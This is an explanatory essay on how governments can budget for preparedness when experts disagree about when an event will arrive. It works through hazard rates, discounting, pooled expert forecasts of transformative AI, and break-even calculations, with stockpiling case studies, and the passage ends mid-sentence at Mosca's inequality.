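# How much to spend on preparing for an event whose date experts dispute

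## The spending decision and the terms it needs

Preparedness budgeting means deciding how much to spend now to reduce the damage a harmful event does when it comes. Governments face this decision with pandemics, extreme solar storms (eruptions on the sun strong enough to disrupt power grids and satellites), and transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A government with a fixed budget that pays for an emergency hospital this year must give up something else, and some voters will usually notice the loss.

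The problem is hard because nobody knows when such an event will happen, and experts often disagree about the date by decades or even generations. An expert who expects the event within ten years sees an idle stockpile as ordinary prudence, while one who expects it in two hundred years sees it as money wasted on supplies that will expire before they are needed. Both may be reasoning well, but the finance minister still has to set a budget by the end of the year.

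### Preparing, preventing, responding

Budget debates often blur three kinds of disaster spending that the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines separately in its standard glossary. Prevention avoids a risk altogether, for example through a dam that eliminates flooding, a ban on settling in a dangerous place, or vaccination (UNDRR, *Prevention*). Preparedness is the knowledge and capacity that people build up to anticipate a disaster, respond to it and recover, through measures such as contingency plans, stockpiles, training and field exercises (UNDRR, *Preparedness*, 2017). Response is action directly before, during or just after the event to save lives and meet basic needs, and it works well only if people prepared earlier (UNDRR, *Response*, 2017).

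Preparedness spending is money spent before an event to reduce the harm it does. Prevention lowers the chance that the event happens, while preparation reduces only the loss. Preparation therefore helps only if the event happens and the measures are ready in time. A vaccine can serve either purpose, as prevention if people receive it before an outbreak or as preparation if it is stored for use during one.

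### The clock and the bill

The arrival date is the unknown time at which the event happens. Because this date is unknown, analysts work with the arrival rate, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. A "100-year flood", as the US Geological Survey's *100 year flood* explains, has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a 10-year flood has a 10% chance. A town that had a 100-year flood last year still has a 1% chance of another this year, although the name leads people to think it has 99 safe years ahead. The chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is about 26%.

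If an event's rate never changes, the average wait is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 1% a year means an average wait of 100 years. The median wait is shorter because a few very long waits pull the average up. *Exponential*, in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the median as 0.693 divided by the rate, which is 69 years for the 100-year flood. The flood therefore has an even chance of arriving at least three decades before the 100-year average.

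The assumption of a constant rate suits events whose chance of happening doesn't depend on how long you have waited, such as the ticks of a Geiger counter. It probably suits a new technology rather badly, since each year of progress may bring the date closer. But NIST points out that one can approximate a changing rate with a series of constant ones, each covering a short period, so a constant rate is a fair place to start.

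Lead time is the time between deciding to build a capability and being able to use it. Suppose a vaccine factory takes five years to build, and the pandemic it is meant for has a 2% chance of starting each year. There is then nearly a 10% chance that the pandemic starts before the factory is finished.

Shelf life is how long a preparation stays useful before it expires or becomes obsolete. Medicines that cost 20 million and expire after five years cost about 4 million a year for as long as the government wants to stock them. Upkeep is the broader yearly cost of keeping a finished capability ready, including storage, testing and staff who know how the equipment works.

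Upkeep costs much less than the initial purchase, so it is easy to cut. In 2006 California bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals for $18.3 million each, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. In 2011 the governor cut the $1.7 million that kept their supplies fresh and their crews on call. While the legislature was still debating that budget, one of its members warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California’s ‘hospitals in a box’* (2011) that without maintenance the hospitals would be "as good as useless in a disaster", because staff would lose too much time recalibrating equipment and replacing old medicines. The hospitals were part of a larger reserve that included ventilators and masks. The reserve had cost more than $200 million to set up, the reporter Lance Williams said in the Center for Public Integrity's *Q&A*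 (2020), and the state gave it up to save about $5.8 million a year. By the spring of 2020, with Covid-19 spreading, Californian hospitals were rationing masks.

Nine years of that upkeep would have cost about $52 million. But the state had a $26 billion deficit when it made the cut, and nobody in 2011 could have known the wait would be only nine years.

The last of the ordinary terms is discounting, which converts future money into today's money. A sum due later counts for less, partly because people prefer to have things sooner and partly because they expect to be richer later. At 3% a year, 100 due next year counts as about 97 today, and 100 due in fifty years counts as about 23. At 7%, 100 due in fifty years counts as just over 3. For an event that may be generations away, the choice of rate can matter as much as anything the experts think about the event.

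Governments do not agree on the discount rate either. OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, uses 7% in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. At that rate, a $200 million cost counts as $187 million if it starts a year later and $163 million if it starts three years later. The UK's HM Treasury uses 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75, and 2.5% after that.

HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, published in June 2026, divides the 3.5% discount rate into 0.5% for impatience, 2% for expected growth in consumption, and 1% for catastrophic risk. The 1% doesn't fit preparedness well. It makes sense for an ordinary project such as a road, because a catastrophe could wipe out the benefits, but an emergency capability starts to provide its benefits when a catastrophe happens.

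### Odds that people agree on, and odds they do not

Car insurers have little reason to argue about how often crashes happen, because they can count plenty of past ones. In *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) use car crashes as their example of a risk whose likelihood anyone can calculate. They contrast this with things like land use or global economic growth decades ahead, where an estimate of the odds would be neither reliable nor possible to check. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, using "risk" for chances that people can reliably quantify and "uncertainty" for the rest.

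The term now in common use for the harder case is deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, took the phrase from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy and gave it a precise meaning. Uncertainty is deep when the analysts do not know, or the people making the decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

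1. which model describes how the important variables affect one another;
2. which probabilities to put on the model's uncertain inputs;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Uncertainty is still deep when experts disagree about the arrival rate, even if each is quite sure of their own estimate. *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (Lempert, 2014) later restated the definition, keeping models and probabilities but leaving out values. The shorter version is enough for a dispute about dates, although disagreements over values tend to return through the discount rate.

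Two competent analysts can reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake, as a rough calculation for New Orleans by Kalra and colleagues shows. Protecting the city against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class, would cost about $20 billion. If such a hurricane has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting in any year, the losses avoided are worth about $6 billion today at a 3% discount rate and $1.3 billion at 7%, so the city should not build at either rate. If climate change and sinking land make these floods five times as likely over the century, which was within the range of estimates at the time, the benefit rises to $23 billion at 3%, and the city should build. At 7% it is only $2.4 billion, and the city should not. Replacing the insurers' damage figure with a fuller one, three times as large, doubles the benefit at 3% to $46 billion.

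Standard decision analysis doesn't put the harder case in its own category, because it treats a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can always state, however shaky it is. If three experts give three arrival rates, the analyst combines them. Kalra and colleagues accept that analysts can sometimes do this, but object that there is no strong method for choosing the numbers for something as new as a changed climate.

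Lempert has a more practical worry. He argues that presenting a deep dispute as if the odds were settled encourages overconfidence and lets opponents attack the forecast, which may be harder to defend than the policy itself. He doesn't suggest that officials abandon models, since people also make plenty of mistakes without them. He and his colleagues propose robust decision making, which looks for plans that work tolerably well whoever turns out to be right.

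### The ministry

In this invented example, a ministry is deciding whether to build the capability to respond to one harmful event. All sums are in millions.

| Item | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 10 | due now; takes three years |
| Stage two | 90 | due in year three; takes one year |
| Upkeep | 5 a year | from completion until the event |
| Loss that a finished capability averts | 1,000 | when the event happens |
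| Discount rate | 3% a year | throughout |

The ministry has asked three experts about the event. Their estimates of its arrival rate are 10%, 3% and 0.5% a year. Each thinks the rate is constant, which implies average waits of 10, 33 and 200 years.

The full lead time is four years. If the event comes in year two, the ministry has spent 10 and averted nothing, because a half-built capability is useless. But most of the money is due late (the 90 counts as about 82 in today's money), so the ministry can decide first whether to start and, three years later, whether to finish.

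The case is deliberately simplified. The event happens only once and does the same damage whenever it comes. Building the capability does not make the event less likely, so it is pure preparation. The experts agree about the costs, the loss and the discount rate, so of the items in the definition of deep uncertainty, only the probabilities are in dispute. Real disputes are seldom this simple, and with transformative AI people also disagree about what the event would be and how much of the harm any preparation could avert. But a method that cannot handle the ministry's problem is unlikely to handle these harder ones.

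### Three tempting shortcuts

Picking one expert would be quickest, but the highest of the three rates is twenty times the lowest, so that choice could determine the budget before anyone has discussed the capability. The choice is also hard to make impartially. Kalra and colleagues observe that when people know the assumptions will drive the result, they tend to press for the ones that favour the option they already wanted.

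An expert's own confidence is not much of a guide either. Each year the US Federal Reserve asks economists for a range that they are 90% sure will contain the next year's economic growth. Kalra and colleagues report that growth fell outside the range in six of the eighteen years from 1993 to 2010, when accurate ranges would have missed in about two. Those forecasts looked only one year ahead, at a quantity with decades of data. Still, picking one expert would do no harm if the same plan came out best under all three rates, and checking that requires calculating the best plan under each rate.

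The result of averaging the experts' estimates depends on what is averaged. The three waits average 81 years, but the three rates average 4.5% a year, which means a wait of about 22 years. These answers differ by a factor of more than three, and there is no reason yet to trust either. A single figure also hides how much the experts disagree. Lempert borrows the old term "uncertainty absorption" for this problem, in which experts pass on their inference without the evidence and the minister cannot judge how good it is.

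The remaining option is to wait until the experts agree. Better information is worth something, and a ministry that commits 100 the year before a discovery settles the question will look foolish. But agreement may never come. Kalra and colleagues note that further research on climate change may widen the range of estimates, and Lempert and colleagues warn that requiring everyone to accept the same assumptions first may end in gridlock. The ministry's four years of lead time don't begin until it stops waiting, and the event could happen in any of those years. Whether the delay costs more than it saves depends on how fast the experts are learning and how much the ministry could do at low cost in the meantime.

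## Turning disputed dates into probabilities

Forecasters of transformative AI disagree about as widely as the ministry's three experts, whose rates differ by a factor of twenty. The AI forecasters also publish their definitions, odds and changes of mind, so anyone can check where the disagreement comes from and try out ways of combining the forecasts.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65%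 chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

The group had changed its mind quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Then METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

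In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in November by the news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may arrive as soon as 2027.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a much wider range in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. He was forecasting the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours, and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, runs from 3 to 100 years.

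The later dates come mostly from large panels. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and most recently asked them in April and May 2026 when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065.

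It is easy to forget that these dates are conditional. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the chance doesn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. Ord also cites individuals who expect late dates, including Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

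### Earlier dates, but not closer together

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), found that forecast dates had moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power. Forecasts can move earlier without getting closer together, and the dates given by the AI Futures Project and the median panel expert are still more than two decades apart.

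For a budget, the disagreement has arguably grown. Ord recalls that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "short" meant 10 to 20 years and "long" meant more than 30, if it happened this century at all. The yearly arrival rate is 0.693 divided by the median wait, so a median of 15 years implies a rate of nearly 5%, and one of 30 years a little over 2%, or less for those who doubted it would happen this century. Today the AI Futures Project's figures suggest a wait of roughly a year and a half, which gives a rate of about 46%, some twenty times the rate implied by the panel's wait of about 30 years.

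The panel answered about six months before METR's report, and its members may well give earlier dates now. But their views had moved only slowly before then. In mid-2025, experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 at an average of 7.86 on a ten-point scale, and nine months later the same experts gave an average of 8.06.

Part of the gap comes from definitions, which can move a date by decades even when the same people answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but it gave a 50% chance that all occupations could be fully automated only by 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, since a machine that does every task better could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues report that wording a question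 about the same event differently can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* includes evidence that the earlier date, from the question about tasks, has had far more coverage than the later one, from the question about occupations. It combines the answers to both questions into a single estimate.

Different definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's. The panel's event, beating nine in ten professionals on 90% of tasks, is easier than the AI Futures Project's, beating top experts on virtually all tasks. It ought to come sooner, yet the panel expects it much later. The panel's conditions about price and commercial sale push its date back somewhat, but probably by years and not decades. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that much disagreement remains when definitions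 and information are the same. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. People can therefore agree on when the technology will arrive and still expect its effects to be small or to come much later. A ministry should ask its experts when they expect the harm it is preparing for, because the date when a machine reaches some level of ability may be a poor substitute.

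### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave the rest of us with a broad distribution, one that spreads probability over many years. Someone confident in a narrow range of dates must believe that equally able people who favor other dates are almost certainly wrong. Yet when two equally good forecasters disagree, each should expect to have the worse view about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one is well placed to judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

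Ord's other reason is that forecasters known for a firm date often have broad distributions themselves. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Ord suggests that a listener would do better to remember "no idea when it will happen" than "4 years", which most people would hear as three to five.

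Ord also warns ministers not to treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't, just because the experts also think "no eruption" is credible. Ord doesn't think waiting will help either, because the uncertainty will probably last until the event arrives. He advises planners to hedge against early arrival while keeping some slow projects going.

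The AI Futures Project's surprise in November supports part of this. Its members had studied the question for years and had just become more confident when they saw evidence that was very unlikely under their own model, so their distributions were probably too narrow. But progress was faster than they had thought, which does little to support the later dates in Ord's range.

### Pooling the ministry's experts

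The simplest way to build a broad distribution is to average the experts' probabilities, a method statisticians call a linear pool. For each date, the ministry averages the three experts' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. The result is a single probability distribution over dates, called the pooled distribution.

We can imagine 3,000 copies of the ministry, each in its own world. The event has a 10% arrival rate in 1,000 of the worlds, 3% in another 1,000, and 0.5% in the rest. The ministry doesn't know which kind of world it lives in, and equal weights mean that it thinks each kind equally likely. In the first year the event happens in about 100, 30 and 5 of the worlds respectively, for a total of about 135 out of 3,000, or 4.5%.

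If a world has an arrival rate r, the chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−rt). The number of worlds still waiting therefore shrinks at a different speed in each group:

| Quiet years so far | 10% worlds still waiting | 3% worlds still waiting | 0.5% worlds still waiting | Pooled arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 368 | 741 | 951 | 3.1% |
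| 20 | 135 | 549 | 905 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 7 | 223 | 779 | 1.1% |

After 20 years, the event has still not happened in 1,589 worlds, and it will happen in about 34 of them (2.2%) in the next year. The rate falls because most of the dangerous worlds have already had their event, not because any individual world has become safer. A ministry that has not yet seen the event therefore has good reason to think it lives in one of the less dangerous worlds. The 10% expert's weight has fallen from a third to less than a tenth. In the very long run, the pooled rate approaches 0.5%, the lowest of the three experts' estimates.

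The same count gives a pooled median of about 23 years, by which time the event has happened in half of the 3,000 worlds. The 80% interval is wide, from about two and a half years to about 240.

Averaging the experts' waits gives 81 years, which is the correct mean wait across all 3,000 worlds. But by year 81 the event has already happened in about three quarters of those worlds. The mean also depends heavily on the expert with the longest estimate. If that expert said 400 years instead of 200, the mean would rise from 81 to 148 years, while the pooled median would rise only from 23 to 25.

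The ministry will misjudge the risk if it treats either average as a constant rate. The average wait of 81 years converts to 1.2% a year, which gives a 5% chance that the event comes during the four years it takes to build the capability. The pooled distribution gives 15%. The average rate of 4.5% a year gives 16% over those four years, but only a 1% chance of a century without the event, compared with 22% from the pooled distribution. So the average rate is fine for a short project but badly wrong for anything the ministry must pay to maintain for generations.

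Forecasters also use cruder summaries. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median of the forecasters' medians, which was 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. In the ministry's case, where the experts' medians are 7, 23 and 139 years, this method also gives 23, but the match is a coincidence. The method ignores how far the other two medians are from the middle one, so the answer would still be 23 if the longest had been ten thousand years.

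The pooled rate falls during quiet years only if the ministry updates the weight it gives each expert. Suppose that after 20 quiet years it hires three new experts, hears the same three rates and weights them equally again. The pooled rate will return to 4.5%, as if those 20 years had not happened. That can be right, for example if the new 10% expert has fresh evidence that the danger has recently grown. Otherwise the ministry is ignoring the only test its experts' rates have faced.

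Experts' rates for AI also change over time. Ord gives AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a century. These figures imply a rate of 4% to 5% a year for the next five years, 6% to 7% from then until 2038, and less than 2% after that. The rate rises because of progress, and later falls for the same reason as in the ministry's table. If AI has still not arrived by 2060, the problem probably turned out to be much harder than it looked. A constant rate suits extreme solar storms better, though experts dispute that rate too.

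### Whether the experts deserve equal weight

Ord's argument depends on the experts being peers, and recent forecasts suggest that they aren't quite. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but still expected a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved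 hundreds of other important open problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made similar errors. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a test of hard programming tasks would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

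This seems a good reason to give more weight to the forecasters with early dates, but not all of it. Test scores are only indirect evidence about the event, and no forecast of the event itself has come due yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still give different dates, because one of them thinks the tests are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and the cautious forecasters did no worse on that question.

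For the ministry, doubling the 10% expert's weight raises the pooled rate from 4.5% to 5.9% and brings the median forward from 23 years to 15. Doubling the 0.5% expert's weight instead lowers the rate to 3.5% and pushes the median out to 38 years. These differences are large for a spending decision made this year, but they shrink if the event doesn't happen. After 50 years without it, doubling the 10% expert's weight raises the pooled rate only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

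Experts who share evidence cause a similar problem. If the ministry consults a fourth expert who uses the same model as the 10% expert, and weights all four equally, the result is the same as doubling the 10% expert's weight. The median moves forward by eight years even though the ministry has learned nothing new. The November forecasts carry this risk. METR's report was the biggest single influence on Lifland and colleagues, so a ministry that treated their forecasts as independent would count much of METR's evidence several times. It would do better to ask what each forecast rests on and divide the weight among bodies of evidence instead of people.

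Many members of large panels may have thought little about dates. The AI Futures Project complained in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that most experts don't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. That shows some effort, but a survey covers several subjects, and 44 minutes is not long for a question that others work on full time.

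The pooled median also hides how much the experts disagree. If all three of the ministry's experts had said 3% a year, the median would be 23 years, the same as the ministry gets from experts who say 10%, 3% and 0.5%. But the experts who agree give an 11% chance of the event within four years and a 5% chance of no event for a century, against 15% and 22% for those who disagree. Giving the minister the three separate rates along with the pooled one takes a few extra lines in a briefing. Some analysts refuse to pool at all when experts disagree this much.

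## Break-even rates and lead times

The experts' disagreement matters only if it changes whether the ministry should build the capability. To check that, the ministry needs to know what the capability is worth at each arrival rate, and the break-even rate at which it is worth what it costs.

### What the capability is worth

Let h be the arrival rate and r the discount rate, which is 3% a year. The value of starting to build today, in today's money, is

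V(h) = −10 + e^(−3(h+r)) × [ (1000h − 5)/(h+r) × e^(−(h+r)) − 90 ]

The fraction is the value of a finished capability on the day it is ready. The capability averts a loss of 1,000 if the event happens, which has a chance of h each year, so it saves 1000h a year on average, minus 5 for upkeep. For the expert who says 3%, the net saving is 25 a year. If the saving were permanent, its value would be 25 divided by the 3% discount rate. But the saving stops when the event happens, which works like extra discounting, so the ministry adds the 3% annual chance of the event to the discount rate and divides 25 by 6%, which gives 417.

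The rest of the formula converts that sum to today's value. Stage two takes a year, so the formula multiplies by e^(−(h+r)) to account for discounting and for the chance that the event happens during that year. This reduces the 417 to 392, and subtracting the 90 for stage two leaves 302. Stage one takes three years, so multiplying by e^(−3(h+r)) makes the same correction and leaves 253. The correction applies to the 90 too, because the ministry won't pay for stage two if the event has already happened. The 10 for stage one is due today in every case, so subtracting it in full gives a final value of 243.

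The table repeats the calculation for other rates, and also for the 7% discount rate that OIRA uses.

| Assumption about the event | Value at a 3% discount rate | Value at a 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate of 10% a year | +364 | +219 |
| Arrival rate of 3% a year | +243 | +91 |
| Arrival rate of 0.5% a year | −91 | −82 |
| Average of the three values above | +172 | +76 |
| Average wait (81 years) treated as the truth | +57 | −16 |
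| Average rate (4.5%) treated as the truth | +313 | +146 |

By the 0.5% expert's estimate, the average saving of 5 a year equals the upkeep, so even a finished capability has no net value and the ministry loses everything it spends on building it.

The average of the three values is the right figure for a ministry that gives its experts equal weight, because it is the average result across the 3,000 worlds. The average falls below zero only if the 0.5% expert gets more than about 77% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally. Doubling one expert's weight moved the median date by up to 15 years, but the average stayed above zero, so the decision didn't change.

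The two averages that misled the ministry about dates also give it the wrong value for the capability. With the average wait of 81 years, the estimate is a third of the correct value at a 3% discount rate, and at 7% the ministry would reject a capability worth 76. With the average rate, the estimate is nearly double the correct value at either discount rate.

### Where the answer changes

The break-even rate is about 0.9% a year, or an average wait of about 110 years. The experts therefore only need to agree on whether the rate is above or below 0.9%, not on a date, and two of the three give estimates far above it. At a 7% discount rate, the break-even rate rises to about 1.45% a year, or an average wait of 69 years.

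A capability that already exists has a lower break-even rate, because the ministry has already paid to build it. Upkeep of 5 a year is worth paying when 1000h is more than 5, which means when the rate h is above 0.5%. If the rate is between 0.5% and 0.9%, the ministry should keep an existing capability but not build a new one. California's cut in 2011 was a decision about upkeep, so the lower kind of threshold applied.

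The capability also stops being worth building above a certain rate. Its value peaks at about 366 when the rate is near 9% a year, then falls because the event increasingly comes before the capability is ready. At the 46% a year implied by the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI, the value would be about 100. It reaches zero again when the expected wait is just under a year, at which point there is less than a 2% chance that the four years of construction will finish before the event. A minister who expects the event that soon should buy something that works within months.

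If the ministry could pay 100 and have the capability today, the capability's average value would be about 283 instead of 172. The four-year lead time therefore reduces its value by about 111, which is more than its price. About 80% of that loss comes from cases where the 10% expert is right, and the rest from cases where the 3% expert is right. If the 0.5% expert is right, the ministry does better by paying later.

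*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations* (2023) estimates the cost of lead time by comparing building vaccine factories in advance with building them as fast as possible once a pandemic starts. Building enough capacity in advance to vaccinate 70% of the world's people within six months would have an expected net value of $735 billion. This is over $500 billion more than waiting, because it would cut the length of the vaccination campaign by more than half.

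### Drugs that expire

Governments that stockpile antiviral drugs for a flu pandemic face a problem like the ministry's, but with little lead time and a short shelf life. Balicer, Huerta and colleagues (2005), in *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, calculated the break-even for Israel. They expected a pandemic to make a quarter of the population ill and cost the economy $523.5 million in health care and lost work. They used an arrival rate of 3% a year because the twentieth century had three flu pandemics. At that rate, each dollar spent on the drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, would save $2.44 if doctors gave it to all patients and $3.68 if they gave it only to patients at high risk. Giving it to the whole population throughout the pandemic would save 38 cents per dollar.

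Their main finding was that stockpiling saves money if pandemics come more than once every 80 years, even under the most unfavorable assumptions. According to the appendix, this applies only to treating high-risk patients. Under the central assumptions, at one pandemic a century, that strategy returns $1.23 per dollar while all the others lose money. Savings rise in proportion to how often pandemics occur, so treating all patients breaks even at about one pandemic in 81 years.

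These figures leave out the value of the lives saved, partly because nobody had yet measured whether the drug prevented deaths. Balicer and colleagues estimated that including that value would raise the returns more than sixfold. The break-even for treating everyone would then rise from about 80 years to nearly 500. Disagreement about whether the drug prevents deaths can therefore affect the budget as much as disagreement about the date.

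*Cost-effectiveness of Antiviral Stockpiling and Near-Patient Testing for Potential Influenza Pandemic* (Siddiqui and Edmunds, 2008) evaluates the UK government's purchase of 14.6 million courses of oseltamivir, which cost about £234 million at £16 each. The drug lasted five years and the paper assumed that the next pandemic was 30 years away, so the health service would need to buy the stock six times and pay £1 a year to store each course. Purchases and storage have a present value of roughly £1.2 billion, which is most of the program's total cost of £1.36 billion.

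They measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one. Each cost about £1,900 if the pandemic was as deadly as that of 1918, and £13,700 if it was like those of 1957 and 1968. Both are well under the £30,000 they took as the limit for good value. With a 45-year wait, the costs rise to £3,800 and £28,000. These figures assume that the drug is as effective at preventing deaths as it is at preventing hospital stays.

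Siddiqui and Edmunds recognized that pandemics arrive at random, but their main calculation put the next one exactly 30 years away, which probably makes the stockpile look worse than it is. If the wait is random and averages 30 years, the ministry's method gives a benefit about 40% higher and a cost about a fifth lower, because some pandemics arrive while the first batch is still in the warehouse.

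Newall, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Cost-effectiveness of Pharmaceutical-based Pandemic Influenza Mitigation Strategies*, found no reliable estimates of when the next pandemic would occur, so they assumed a wait of five years in their analysis for Australia. Under that assumption, treating patients with antivirals cost about A$909 per year of life saved. When they assumed a milder pandemic 30 years later, every strategy cost more than A$50,000 per year of life saved. The cost rose because fewer people would die and because the longer wait meant heavier discounting and more restocking. Newall and colleagues acknowledged that their favorable results depended on a severe pandemic coming soon.

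Shelf life matters even more for vaccines. *Economic Analysis of Pandemic Influenza Vaccination Strategies in Singapore* (Lee, Tok and colleagues, 2009) calculates the most a country should pay each year for protection, as an insurance premium. For a vaccine that is 60% effective, in a pandemic that makes 30% of people ill, the premium is $53.80 per person if the pandemic is about to start, $5.37 if the probability is spread over 10 years and $1.79 if it is spread over 30. The vaccine costs $46.40 per person. If it keeps for five years, that is about $9.30 a year, so stockpiling is worth the cost only if the expected wait is under six years. If it keeps for three, the limit is about three and a half years.

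### How much the date matters

Drake, Chalabi and Coker (2013), in *Buy now, saved later?*, tested how much the date matters compared with other inputs. They modeled a stockpile of one million drug courses for Cambodia and calculated its cost per healthy year of life saved. When they varied only the wait until the next pandemic, using the gaps between past ones, the cost ranged from $112 to $3,599. They then ran the model 20,000 times, varying six inputs at once, including the drug's effectiveness and price and how many patients died. The wait and the discount rate had the most influence. A 1% increase in either raised the cost per healthy year by slightly more than 2% on average, while a 1% change in any other input changed it by about 1%.

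A higher discount rate also raises the cost of a healthy year more when the wait is longer. That cost is proportional to (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the wait in years. At a 3% discount rate, a 14-year wait multiplies the cost by 1.5 and a 66-year wait by 7. At 7%, the same waits multiply it by 2.6 and 87. These figures exclude restocking, which Drake and colleagues left out for simplicity and which would raise the cost of long waits further.

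The mean cost of a healthy year across the 20,000 runs was $28,375, but the median was $911. The mean is a poor guide. If a pandemic comes 60 years from now and kills few people, the cost per healthy year is enormous, although the government has lost no more than the price of the drugs. It makes more sense to average the costs and benefits separately and then compare them, as the ministry does.

Drake and colleagues also suggest that every quiet year brings the next pandemic closer, so a stockpile becomes better value just as politicians lose interest. That would be true if pandemics came at fairly regular intervals. If the arrival rate is constant, a quiet year doesn't change the chance of a pandemic the following year, and in the ministry's pooled distribution it lowers that chance.

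A stockpile can be worth buying on average even if it will probably lose money. In *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, Watson, Chen and colleagues (2017) assumed about a 39% probability of a UK pandemic within the drug's shelf life, which was ten years by then. They also reduced the drug's estimated effect on deaths because the evidence was weak. The £560 million stockpile had an expected net benefit of £444 million but lost money in 77% of cases. The expected gain came from rare, severe pandemics.

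The ministry's odds are better, but by less than you might expect from its average of +172. Building loses money if the event comes in the first four years or after about year 53, which happens in 48% of the pooled worlds.

### Secrets that have to last

Replacing the internet's encryption has an unusually long lead time. Much online traffic relies on two methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, that a large enough quantum computer could break. Engineers are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics meant to resist such attacks. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have such a computer. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already recording messages for this purpose.

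The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to a single inequality:

x + y > z

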